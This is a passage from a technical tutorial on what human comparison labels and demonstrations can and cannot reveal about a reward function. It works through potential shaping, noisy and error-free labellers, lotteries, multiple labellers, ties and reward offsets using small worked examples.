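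The example has ten rewards to learn, one for each of the two actions in each of the five non-terminal states. Comparisons of whole trajectories fix five independent numbers. One is the gap between the short and long routes. The other four come from comparing trajectories that differ only in the action taken in A, B, C or D. These comparisons show that the two actions in each of those states are equally good. The remaining five numbers are the potentials of the five states, which the learner can choose freely. Knowing the exact returns would fix only one more number, the potential at the start.

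That last number affects every trajectory equally, so comparisons can show which of two routes the person prefers, but not whether they would rather stay at home.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives an even smaller example, in which the only trajectory visits a state $a$ and then a state $b$. Adding 1 to the reward of $a$ and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from the reward of $b$ leaves the return unchanged. Even if the return did change, comparisons could not reveal anything about the two rewards, because there is no second trajectory to compare.

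Potential shaping gets its name from physics, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the analogy. The work needed to lift a weight depends on its starting and final heights but not on the path between them, and physicists call a force field with this property conservative. Similarly, the shaping terms contribute an amount that depends only on where a trajectory starts and ends and, with discounting, on the number of steps. The paper calls a reward function conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return, and proves that every such reward consists purely of shaping terms. This gives another way to do the harder half of the proof, because the difference between two rewards that fit the same comparisons is conservative on the reachable part of the environment.

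### Segments of any length

If the labeller can compare segments that start and end anywhere, the telescoping terms no longer have to cancel. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible segments determine the reward up to a mask of impossible transitions, which means the comparisons fix the reward of every transition that can happen.

The proof uses a comparison between a single transition and an empty segment, which has no steps and a return of 0. The difference in return is then the reward of the transition itself:

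$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the labeller prefers the transition to nothing. In the example, a labeller with $\beta = 1$ prefers any single step to nothing 26.9% of the time, from which the learner can tell that each step has a reward of −1. Ten comparisons of this kind fix all ten rewards.

The shaped reward with a potential of 1 at A shows which comparisons are sensitive to shaping. The percentages are the probabilities that the labeller prefers the first option:

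| First option | Second option | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, A, Exit | Start, B, C, D, Exit | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Start, A, Exit | Start, B, C | 50% | 50% |
| Start, A | Start, B | 50% | 71.1% |
| A, Exit | D, Exit | 50% | 26.9% |
| Start, A | Nothing | 26.9% | 47.5% |

A segment that ends in A after one step gains 0.9, and one that begins in A loses 1. A segment that only passes through A gains and loses the same amount, so the second row stays at 50% even though one of its segments stops halfway along the long route. Comparing two segments that begin in A would also give the same answers under either reward, since each would lose 1.

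Some of these comparisons would be very strange to ask for, because the labeller would have to decide whether a single step is better than an empty screen. That requires a firm idea of what is worth exactly nothing. Skalse and colleagues attribute the strength of the result to how permissive these comparisons are, and they note that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

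Comparisons of segments with different lengths can also determine the rewards, without the empty segment. For example, the labeller could compare the first step of the short route with the whole route. The returns differ by 0.9 times the reward of the second step, from A to the exit, so if the labeller prefers the first step alone 71.1% of the time, that reward is −1. The learner can then compare the second step with any other single step to find that step's reward. If all the segments have the same length, however, a constant added to every reward may go undetected.

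Even this version requires the labeller to judge an unfinished journey without considering how it will continue. Most people who saw one agent arrive at A and another arrive at B would probably prefer the first, because it is closer to the exit. Under the return model, this preference would count as evidence that the step to A has a higher reward than the step to B.

The theorem also requires segments from places that the agent never reaches. In the cellar example, somebody has to stage or simulate the step up to A before the labeller can judge it. Trajectories from the start never include this step, so whole-trajectory comparisons leave the rewards of all unreachable transitions undetermined, while segment comparisons leave only those of impossible transitions undetermined.

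### Side by side with demonstrations

The table compares these classes with those for demonstrations, using the theorems of Skalse and colleagues. The last column shows how many of the reward function's ten degrees of freedom the data fix in the two-route example, ignoring impossible transitions.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that remain possible | Independent numbers fixed |
|---|---|---|
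| Optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations | 4, and the sign of a fifth |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Potential shaping, successor redistribution | 5 |
| Trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Potential shaping, successor redistribution, mask of unreachable transitions | 5 |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | $k$-initial potential shaping, mask of unreachable transitions | 5 |
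| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Zero-initial potential shaping, mask of unreachable transitions | 6 |
| Boltzmann comparisons of segments of any length | Mask of impossible transitions | 10 |

An optimal policy that uses every optimal action shows that the two actions in each of A, B, C and D are equally good, which accounts for the four numbers. It also shows that the short route is better than the long one but not by how much.

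Whole-trajectory comparisons never leave the reward function more ambiguous than trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator do, because any change to the reward function that doesn't affect the comparisons doesn't affect the demonstrations either. The demonstrations can leave more ambiguity because they are also unaffected by shaping with different potentials at different start states and by successor redistribution.

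### Deterministic tasks with one start state

Neither reason applies if there is only one start state and each action has only one possible outcome. With one start state, every potential is $k$-initial. With one possible outcome per action, successor redistribution can change rewards only on impossible transitions, and the mask already allows those changes. The two lists are then identical, so comparisons of whole trajectories rule out the same rewards as trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

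A learner can even translate one kind of data into the other. Shaping a deterministic task with the optimal value function turns each reward into the optimal advantage of the action taken, so the telescoping sum gives

$$G(\xi) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Two trajectories from the same start share the term $V^*(s_0)$, which cancels in the difference between their returns. The demonstrator's choice frequencies reveal the advantages, so they also reveal how a labeller would compare any two trajectories. The advantages are 0 and 0 on the short route and −1.539, 0, 0 and 0 on the long route, which again gives a difference of 1.539.

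Conversely, the learner can find the advantage of an action in a given state by comparing two trajectories. Both reach the state by the same $n$ steps. One then takes the best action, the other takes the action being evaluated, and both continue optimally. The difference in return is $\gamma^n$ times the advantage. If one action in D were worse than the other by 1, the returns of two such trajectories through D would differ by only 0.729, because three steps come first. With unlimited data the learner can divide by 0.729, but with limited data the smaller difference is harder to measure.

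Text generation with language models is a practical example. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The task is deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. The two responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, so they share a start state, and both run until the model stops writing.

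Their paper concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward function. The model's token probabilities play the part of an MCE-style policy, except that training penalises departures from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of rewarding randomness for its own sake. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between the two responses in the sum

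$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty, not the labeller's inverse temperature. The derivation starts from the sum of rewards, which includes the value of the prompt. This value cancels because the responses share the same prompt. The paper also proves that every class of rewards that fits the comparisons contains one whose reward for each token is the corresponding term in this sum. The policy and the comparisons therefore identify the same class of rewards.

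To examine these token rewards, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In one representative example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The token rewards changed at the false details and barely elsewhere.

This is useful for finding errors, but the comparisons cannot show that the labeller valued each token in this way. Training with a learned reward function usually gives the whole reward at the last token. Since the state contains all the text so far, a potential can subtract the rewards from earlier tokens and add their total at the last one, so both reward functions fit the same comparisons. The token rewards come from choosing one member of the class of reward functions that fit, much as the two-route example can have a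 reward of −1 for every step or a single penalty for taking the long route.

### Several start states

When there is more than one start state, comparisons can show whether journeys from different starts have the same return, which demonstrations cannot. Suppose the agent sometimes begins in C. It then takes two steps to the exit, for a return of −1.9. The short route from Start has the same return, so the labeller should be indifferent between the two.

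If the potential is now 1 at C and 0 elsewhere, the journey from C has a return of −2.9, and the labeller would prefer the short route 73.1% of the time. A demonstrator would behave as before in every state, because they don't choose where to begin. Comparisons therefore reveal whether the person considers one starting situation better than another, which can't be inferred from demonstrations of what they would do in each.

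This works only if the labeller compares trajectories from different starts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, shows that if both responses in every pair answer the same prompt $x$, adding any function $f(x)$ to the reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Each prompt then has its own free constant. A reward model trained this way might give one answer a score of 5 and an answer to another prompt a score of 3, but the labels provide no evidence that the first answer is better.

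*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses to different prompts. It argues that such responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable. Another reason to make these comparisons is that, by the theorem on whole trajectories, they also fix the differences between the prompts' constants. However, people may not be able to make some of these comparisons sensibly, such as whether a good poem is better than a good tax calculation.

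### Random transitions

A labeller sees how a trajectory turned out, but a demonstrator has to choose before knowing the outcome. For example, suppose the lift from the discussion of successor redistribution is a third option at the start, with an even chance of A or B and a reward of −1. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes the lift 27.6% of the time.

If the ride instead has a reward of 0 when it ends in A and −2 when it ends in B, the average is still −1, and the demonstrator still takes the lift 27.6% of the time. But a labeller who compares a journey in which the lift went to A with one in which it went to B would prefer the journey through A more often. The difference in return is 1.539 under the first reward and 3.539 under the second, so the probability of preferring the journey through A rises from 82.3% to 97.2%.

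The return of a finished trajectory is the sum of the rewards for the steps that happened, however likely they were. The equivalence class therefore depends on which transitions are possible and where the agent can start, but not on the probabilities. If the lift went to A 80% of the time, the same rewards would fit the comparisons. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues use a graph of allowed transitions without probabilities.

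A demonstrator's choice depends on the expected value of each action, and therefore on the transition probabilities. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define the set of rewards that each kind of feedback allows. The transition probabilities appear in the definitions for every type of demonstrator they list, but not in those for trajectory comparisons. A single exact comparison probability gives one linear equation for the difference between two returns, and further comparisons narrow the set by adding equations.

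Lazzati and Metelli also introduce comparisons between policies, where someone says which of two ways of acting is better overall. These comparisons again depend on the probabilities, because a policy's value is an average over what might happen. If the labeller in the example judged "always take the lift" as a policy, they would again be unable to tell whether the two outcomes have rewards of −1 and −1 or 0 and −2.

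One might expect the difference between demonstrations and comparisons to disappear if the reward depends only on the state and action, because a ride in the lift then has the same reward wherever it ends. Skalse and colleagues say that Boltzmann-rational policies and Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories leave the same ambiguity in this case. This is true of deterministic tasks with one start state, but it does not hold in general. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show for entropy-regularised demonstrators, the remaining changes to such a reward have the form

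$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{S'}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s)$$

The formula contains the average potential of the possible next states, but a trajectory visits only one of them. The terms therefore cancel along the trajectory only if the next state is certain or all the possible next states have the same potential.

In the lift example, adding a potential of 1 at A and 0 elsewhere raises the lift's reward to −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.55, raises the reward for the direct step to A to −0.1, and lowers the reward for leaving A to −2. The expected returns of the three options at the start don't change, and neither does the demonstrator's behaviour. But a lift journey through A now has a return of −2.35 and one through B has −2.989, so the labeller would prefer the first only 65.5% of the time, down from 82.3%. So comparisons can rule out rewards that demonstrations allow, even when rewards depend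 only on the state and action.

The extra information matters if the environment changes. Suppose someone repairs the lift so that it goes to A 80% of the time, and the reward can again depend on where the ride ends. A reward of 167.3 for a ride to A and −169.3 for a ride to B averages −1 before the repair, so it fits the old demonstrations perfectly. After the repair it averages about 100, and an agent trained on it would take the lift every time, although the short route is still better under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's transition probabilities change, then for any number, there is a reward that fits the old demonstrations and gives that action that expected reward in the new environment.

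Comparisons of whole trajectories from the old building would exclude this reward, because a labeller would see an enormous difference between the two kinds of lift journey. Any reward that fits the comparisons differs from the true one only by shaping and on unreachable transitions. Shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent would still act correctly in the new building, as long as the discount stays the same and the agent can't reach places that were unreachable before.

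## Checking whether labels carry sizes or only an order

A labeller who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who never does, just as a noisy demonstrator can reveal more than a flawless one. A labeller who never errs always prefers the short route, so their labels show that it has the higher return but not that the gap is 1.539.

Information is ordinal if it covers only which option is better, and cardinal if it covers how much better, relative to other differences. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann comparisons of segments leave the reward less ambiguous than error-free comparisons of the same segments. The noisy preference rates determine the error-free ranking, because the better option wins more than half the time, but the ranking does not determine the rates.

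As with demonstrations, labels carry sizes only if mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward between two routes grows. If a labeller is wrong 10% of the time whatever the options, every pair of routes gives log-odds of 2.20, so the log-odds don't add up across pairs as the Boltzmann formula requires. If people label the same pairs repeatedly and the log-odds do add up, the labels carry sizes. If the rates at which people prefer one route to the other are all close to 0% or 100%, or all reflect about the same error rate, it is safer to treat the labels as giving only an order.

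### A gamble that a ranking cannot settle

Labels that carry only an order may not be enough to identify even the best action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a choice between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The gamble gives either a prize or a reward of −10, each with probability one half, and then the episode ends.

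If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A labeller who compares the outcomes without error ranks them the same way in both cases, with the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. The table adds the rates for a noisy labeller with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 |
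|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the gamble | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Optimal action | Gamble | Safe |
| Error-free ranking | Prize, safe, loss | Prize, safe, loss |
| Noisy labeller prefers prize to safe | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| Noisy labeller prefers safe to loss | 73.1% | 73.1% |

We can tell from the noisy labeller's error rates whether the prize or the loss is further from 0. If the prize is 11, they confuse the prize with the safe outcome less often than they confuse the safe outcome with the loss, so the prize must be further from 0. If the prize is 9, they confuse the prize with the safe outcome more often, so the loss must be further from 0. A much more careful labeller would be less useful. With $\beta = 1$, they would wrongly prefer the safe outcome to the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. A dataset of a few hundred labels would probably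 contain no such mistake in either case.

A learner that fits the Boltzmann formula to error-free labels still produces numerical rewards, but the labels don't determine their sizes. The fit keeps improving as the gaps between rewards grow, so something else has to limit them. Suppose the designer caps the difference between the prize and the loss at 20, and each pair appears equally often in the data. The best fit then puts the safe outcome exactly halfway between the other two, which makes the gamble and the safe action equally good whatever the prize is really worth. If prize-versus-safe pairs appear more often than safe-versus-loss pairs, the best fit widens the gap between the prize and the safe outcome, and the agent gambles. The agent's choice would depend on how often the researchers showed each pair.

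One demonstration from an optimal demonstrator resolves the question, because they gamble if the prize is 11 and play safe if it is 9. Comparisons are therefore not always more informative. But the demonstrator would also gamble if the outcome labelled "prize" had a reward of −10 and the "loss" had 11, because the average would still be 0.5. The ranking rules this out. Neither source is therefore "no more ambiguous" than the other, and a learner can infer more from both than from either alone.

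Chance matters in this example because the agent chooses a mixture of outcomes, while the labeller ranks individual outcomes. In a deterministic task, the agent's actions determine the trajectory, so an error-free ranking of all complete trajectories from the starting state is enough to find the best one.

Rankings of shorter segments can fail to identify the best action even in deterministic tasks, as Knox and colleagues show for segments of a fixed length. In a version of their example with a discount of 0.9, an agent can leave a building at once through an emergency exit, with a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. The labeller compares only single steps. Whether each step of the detour has a reward of −1 or −9, the labeller ranks the two steps equally and both above the emergency exit. But the detour has a return of −1.9 in the first case and −17.1 in the second, so the agent should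 take the detour in the first case and the emergency exit in the second. Comparing the emergency exit with the whole detour would distinguish the two cases, but they differ in length, so the labeller can't compare them. Longer segments don't remove the problem in general, because for any fixed length, Knox and colleagues construct a task with a detour one step longer than the segments.

### What an error-free ranking fixes

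If the labeller can compare segments of any length, how much of the reward function the comparisons determine depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on what remains undetermined. Even an error-free ranking of all possible segments never determines the scale of the reward or the rewards of impossible transitions. At worst, it determines the rewards of possible transitions only up to a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, which keeps their order and leaves zeros at zero.

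The upper bound follows from the simplest comparisons. Comparing single steps with each other reveals the order of their rewards, and comparing each step with an empty segment reveals whether its reward is positive, negative or zero. Any change to that order or to those signs would change at least one label.

Longer segments can provide more information because the labeller compares their discounted sums of rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider an environment with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and $1 + \gamma$. Taking the smaller reward twice gives a return of $1 + \gamma$, the same as taking the larger one once. The labeller therefore considers these segments equally good, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only their scale undetermined.

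In the two-route example, too, error-free labels determine everything about the reward except its scale. An error-free labeller judges all single steps equally good and worse than taking no step, so any reward that fits the labels must give all ten actions the same negative number.

Both results depend on exact ties, because without a tie each comparison gives only an inequality. In the environment with two actions, suppose the discount is 0.9 and the larger reward is 1.95 instead of 1.9. Taking the larger reward once is better than taking the smaller one twice, which is worth 1.9, and worse than taking the smaller one three times, which is worth 2.71. The ratio of the larger reward to the smaller therefore lies between 1.9 and 2.71. Taking the larger reward twice is worse than taking the smaller one five times, which is worth 4.095, and this lowers the upper limit on the ratio to 2.155.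 Order labels on longer segments can thus bring the learner closer to the ratio's actual value, as long as the rewards recur in different combinations.

In the gamble, the labels carry only an order. Each outcome ends the episode, so we can't add up several small prizes and compare the total with a loss. The ranking fits any positive prize and any negative loss, which is as much ambiguity as the upper bound allows. These rewards don't all have the same optimal action, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free segment comparisons are not always enough to compute an optimal policy.

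The theory is less complete for whole trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove that an error-free ranking of them cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by $k$-initial potential shaping, by positive scaling or in the rewards of unreachable transitions. They do not prove that these are the only ambiguities, so there may be others.

In the two-route example, knowing only the order adds no ambiguity. The ranking shows that the later choices don't matter and that short is better than long. Any reward with these properties differs from the original only by shaping, scaling and changes to unreachable transitions. Adding the medium route introduces extra ambiguity. The gap between short and medium is 0.81, and the gap between medium and long is 0.729. Shaping and scaling preserve the ratio of these gaps, but the ranking does not determine this ratio, because the medium route would still come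 second if it were almost as good as the short route or almost as bad as the long one. Skalse and colleagues leave the full description of this extra ambiguity as an open problem and note that it may require new kinds of transformation.

### Lotteries

An error-free labeller can still reveal sizes if the questions involve probabilities. Suppose they can choose between the medium route for certain and a lottery that gives the short route with probability $p$ and the long route otherwise. If they judge by expected return, they are indifferent when

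$$-1.9\,p - 3.439\,(1-p) = -2.71$$

which gives $p = 0.474$. The medium route is therefore 47.4% of the way from the long route to the short one. Each answer only shows which side of this point a given lottery falls on, but the learner can start at $p = 0.5$ and halve the remaining range with every answer. Ten answers locate $p$ to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between all such lotteries over trajectories determine the reward up to $k$-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and the rewards of unreachable transitions. Error-free rankings leave these same ambiguities and can leave others.

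The proof relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person maximises the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Skalse and colleagues use the return as the utility. Shifting all returns by a constant corresponds to $k$-initial shaping, and multiplying them by a positive number corresponds to scaling the reward.

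Comparing lotteries also shows directly whether the labeller wants the agent to gamble. The labeller can say whether they prefer an even chance of the prize or the loss to the safe outcome, which is the choice the agent faces. Comparisons between policies work similarly, since a policy in a random environment is a lottery over trajectories.

This method assumes that people rank lotteries by expected return. Someone who dislikes risk might choose the medium route over a lottery with a 60% chance of the short one. The learner would then place the return of the medium route too close to that of the short route.

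### When beta is unknown

The learner has so far known the labeller's inverse temperature. Without it, the data fix only the product of $\beta$ and the reward. Each of these combinations gives a preference for the short route of 82.3%:

| $\beta$ | Reward per step | Gap between the routes | $\beta$ times the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | 15.39 | 1.539 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.539 | 1.539 |
| 10 | −0.1 | 0.1539 | 1.539 |

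The labeller in the first row has strong preferences and judges carelessly, while the one in the last row has weak preferences and judges carefully. We cannot tell them apart by collecting more labels. With $\beta$ unknown, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave exactly the same ambiguity as lotteries do.

The ratios between gaps don't depend on $\beta$, so the learner can still work out whether to gamble. The rates of 75.0% and 73.1% correspond to log-odds of 1.1 and 1. The prize is therefore 1.1 times as far from the safe outcome as the loss is, and the agent should gamble.

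For this reason, Knox and colleagues mostly ignore the temperature in their experiments. They mention one exception, when the loss used to fit the reward includes terms besides the preference labels, because scaling the reward might then affect those terms. The scale also matters when a language model is trained with a penalty for departing from a reference model. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so a designer who doesn't know the scale of the learned reward can't predict how strong a given penalty will be.

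### Several labellers

Most datasets contain labels from many people, who may differ in reliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) gives each labeller $k$ a separate value $\beta_k$, which can be positive, zero or negative. A labeller with $\beta_k = 0$ guesses, and one with a negative value tends to prefer the worse option.

If two people judge the same pair, the learner can compare their reliability. Suppose Ana prefers the short route 82.3% of the time and Ben prefers it 95.6% of the time. Their log-odds are 1.539 and 3.078, so Ben's $\beta$ is twice Ana's. If Carl prefers it 17.7% of the time, his log-odds are −1.539 and his $\beta$ is the negative of Ana's.

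But the long route may be the better one, in which case Carl is reliable and Ana and Ben tend to pick the worse route. Reversing the sign of every reward and every $\beta_k$ leaves their products unchanged, so the labels fit both explanations equally well.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal is the only new ambiguity if the comparisons overlap enough. The pairs judged by labellers who don't guess must link all the trajectories into one network. Shared pairs with unequal returns must also link all of these labellers. Any two solutions that fit the labels are then related by

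$$G'(\xi) = a\,G(\xi) + b, \qquad \beta_k' = \beta_k / a$$

for some constant $b$ and some $a$ other than 0. Setting the largest $|\beta_k|$ to 1 fixes the size of $a$ but leaves its sign open.

Suppose Ana compares only the short route with the medium one, and Ben only the medium with the long. Because they have judged no pair in common, the learner can't even rank the three routes. If both have $\beta = 1$, the log-odds are 0.81 for Ana and 0.729 for Ben. But Ben's log-odds would be the same if his $\beta$ were 2 and the gap half as large, or if his $\beta$ were −1 and the long route were better than the medium one by the same amount.

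Hosseini and colleagues rely on most labellers being reliable to choose the sign of the reward. Their method starts with a reward of 0 for everything and equal trust in all labellers, so the majority determines the direction of the first update. Labellers who agree with that direction then gain influence. In simulations with three reliable labellers and one reversed one, the learned reward pointed in the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable labeller and three reversed ones, it pointed in the wrong direction in all 200. When training started from large random rewards instead, the learned reward pointed in the right direction in 36% of runs with three reliable labellers and 62.5% of runs with one, because the starting values often determined the direction before the labels could.

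The method depends on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the labels alone. One comparison with a known answer, such as between a safe arrival and a crash, would determine the sign without relying on a majority.

Once the sign is right, the learner can use a consistently wrong labeller by reversing their answers. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on 500 comparisons from five simulated labellers, two of them reliable and two guessing. The robot scored 533 when the fifth labeller was consistently wrong and 263 when the fifth also guessed. This advantage appeared in three of the four labeller mixtures where it could be tested, and it disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. A labeller who reverses only some answers, at random, is closer to one who guesses, and the method largely ignores them.

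In all of these experiments, the labellers judged separate sets of pairs, so the theorem does not apply to them. One labeller's answers could be related to another's only through the shared reward model, which gives similar trajectories similar rewards. How well this works depends on the model and the data. The method also assumes that all labellers share one reward function up to sign and scale, so it may wrongly treat a labeller with different priorities as unreliable.

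### Ties and incomparable options

If a labeller must always choose, an even split of answers can mean that the two options are equally good or that the labeller cannot weigh their advantages against each other. Additional labels can distinguish these cases.

Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1970 to allow ties. If the difference in return is $\delta$, the probabilities of "better", "worse" and "equally good" are proportional to $e^{\delta/2}$, $e^{-\delta/2}$ and a constant $\nu$, which reflects how readily the labeller declares a tie. With $\nu = 1$, the labeller calls the short route better than the long one 59.6% of the time, worse 12.8% and equally good 27.6%. The logarithm of the ratio of the first two figures still gives the gap of 1.539. The tie rate also provides a check on the model, because its square divided by the product of the other two rates should be the same for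 every pair.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth label, "incomparable", for cases where a person has several objectives, such as speed and safety, and finds one option better on one objective but worse on another. Researchers often discard such pairs, but Drago and colleagues treat the refusal to choose as information about where the objectives conflict.

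Their model takes the difference $\delta_i$ between the options on each of $d$ objectives and computes the sum $S$ and the spread

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - S/d)^2}$$

The probabilities of the four labels are proportional to $e^{S/2}$ for "better", $e^{-S/2}$ for "worse", $e^{a}$ for "equally good" and $e^{b + cD}$ for "incomparable". The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ describe the labeller, and $c$ measures how strongly the labeller reacts to conflict. With one objective and no "incomparable" label, this is Davidson's model. Also dropping the "equally good" label gives the Bradley-Terry model.

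The table shows the label probabilities for two objectives when $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$:

| Difference in speed and safety | Better | Worse | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84.2% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 0 and 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| 3 and −3 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 93.7% |

A forced choice based on the sum would give 50% in both of the last two rows.

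Doubling the differences between objectives while keeping their sum, and halving $c$, leaves every probability unchanged. So even with unlimited labels, the learner can't tell a severe conflict from a labeller who is sensitive to conflict. A similar ambiguity exists between $\beta$ and the scale of the reward.

Drago and colleagues work out what else remains open when each objective is a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons are varied enough. The labels always identify the sum of the objectives. The rest depends on how many there are:

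- With one objective, there is no conflict and no further ambiguity.
- With two, the learner can recover both objectives apart from the scale of the conflict, but not which is which. Someone has to inspect them to see which one represents safety.
- With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit. An option that is better by 3 on one objective, equal on another and worse by 3 on the last has the same sum and spread as one that is better by 3.46 on one and worse by 1.73 on each of the others. Whole sets of objectives can be rotated in this way without affecting any label.

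This limits which policies the learner can recommend. For any number of objectives, a policy that is optimal for the equally weighted sum of the learned objectives is also optimal for the equally weighted sum of the true ones. With two objectives, any policy that is optimal for some weighting of the learned pair is optimal for some weighting of the true pair. With three, Drago and colleagues guarantee that policies optimal for nearly equal weights of the learned objectives are Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy improves one objective without making another worse. For less equal weights, the guarantee is only approximate.

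The fourth label, "incomparable", also makes fitting harder. It is just as likely when the differences on two objectives are 3 and −3 as when they are −3 and 3, but much less likely at their average, 0 and 0. A bad solution can therefore lie between two good ones, and an algorithm that improves its fit in small steps may get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that every model with more than one objective has this problem if it assigns the four labels sensibly in extreme cases.

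### Absolute anchors

Annotators may also disagree because their tastes differ. If 60% of them prefer one answer from a language model to another, they may all find the two almost equally good, or one answer may please some of them greatly and annoy others. The Bradley-Terry model represents both cases as a small difference in reward.

Some reward models therefore predict two numbers for each response, a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and treat its value to a randomly chosen person as normally distributed. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is then

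$$P = F\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons cannot fix these numbers. Responses with means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 give a preference rate of 76%. So do means of 12 and 11 with the same standard deviations, and means of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 2. Adding a constant to all the means, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, never changes a comparison.

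Their solution is to ask about each response on its own. Choose two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, for instance "acceptable" and "excellent", and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a response reaches them. If $z_1 = F^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = F^{-1}(q_2)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84.1% of people call a response acceptable and 15.9% call it excellent, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures for a second response are 69.1% and 30.9%, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. Direct comparisons of the two responses would split evenly, and only the anchors show that people disagree more about the second.

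The thresholds provide the zero point and the unit that comparisons lack, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. When people compare only answers to the same prompt, a separate constant is left undetermined for each prompt. The thresholds also fix these constants if "acceptable" means the same for every prompt. The values 0 and 2 are a convention, so a mean of 1 has meaning only relative to the thresholds.

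Preference datasets rarely include such judgements, so Fang and colleagues generate them from another reward model's scores or from language models' ratings. They place the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores. On four datasets with diverging preferences, their method outperformed the alternatives they tested at modelling the preferences and at training language models. In a simulation with known values, it also recovered the means and variances. However, the zero point and unit set by generated anchors come from the model that supplied the scores, so they match the annotators' standards only as far as that model does.

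## Handling constant offsets, episode length and termination

An offset is a constant $c$ added to the reward of every non-terminal step. It leaves the difference in reward between any two of these steps unchanged, but it can change the agent's best plan because a longer episode includes the constant more times. Whether comparisons determine the offset depends on the lengths of the segments people compare.

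### Equal and unequal lengths

Over a segment of $n$ steps, the offset adds

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \ldots + \gamma^{n-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

This amount depends only on the number of steps. If both segments in a pair have $n$ steps, both returns change equally, so the difference between them and the Boltzmann probability stay the same. Noise in the labels doesn't help identify $c$, as Knox and colleagues point out. In the gamble, a labeller's error rates revealed how far apart the outcomes were, but the difference in returns between segments of equal length doesn't depend on $c$, so even unlimited noisy labels on such pairs would fit every value of $c$ equally well.

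Now compare a whole episode of $m$ steps with a longer one of $n$ steps. The offset raises the return of the longer episode, relative to the shorter one, by

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^m}{1-\gamma} = c\,\frac{\gamma^m - \gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

This is zero only if $c$ is zero, so the preference rate for such a pair depends on the offset. The result requires the reward after termination to stay at 0. If the steps after termination also received $c$, both episodes would include it at every step forever, and the difference would disappear.

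In the two-route example, $m$ is 2, $n$ is 4 and the expression equals $1.539c$. Adding 2 to every step turns each reward of −1 into +1:

| | Reward of −1 per step | Reward of +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the short route | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| Return of the long route | −3.439 | 3.439 |
| Better route | Short | Long |
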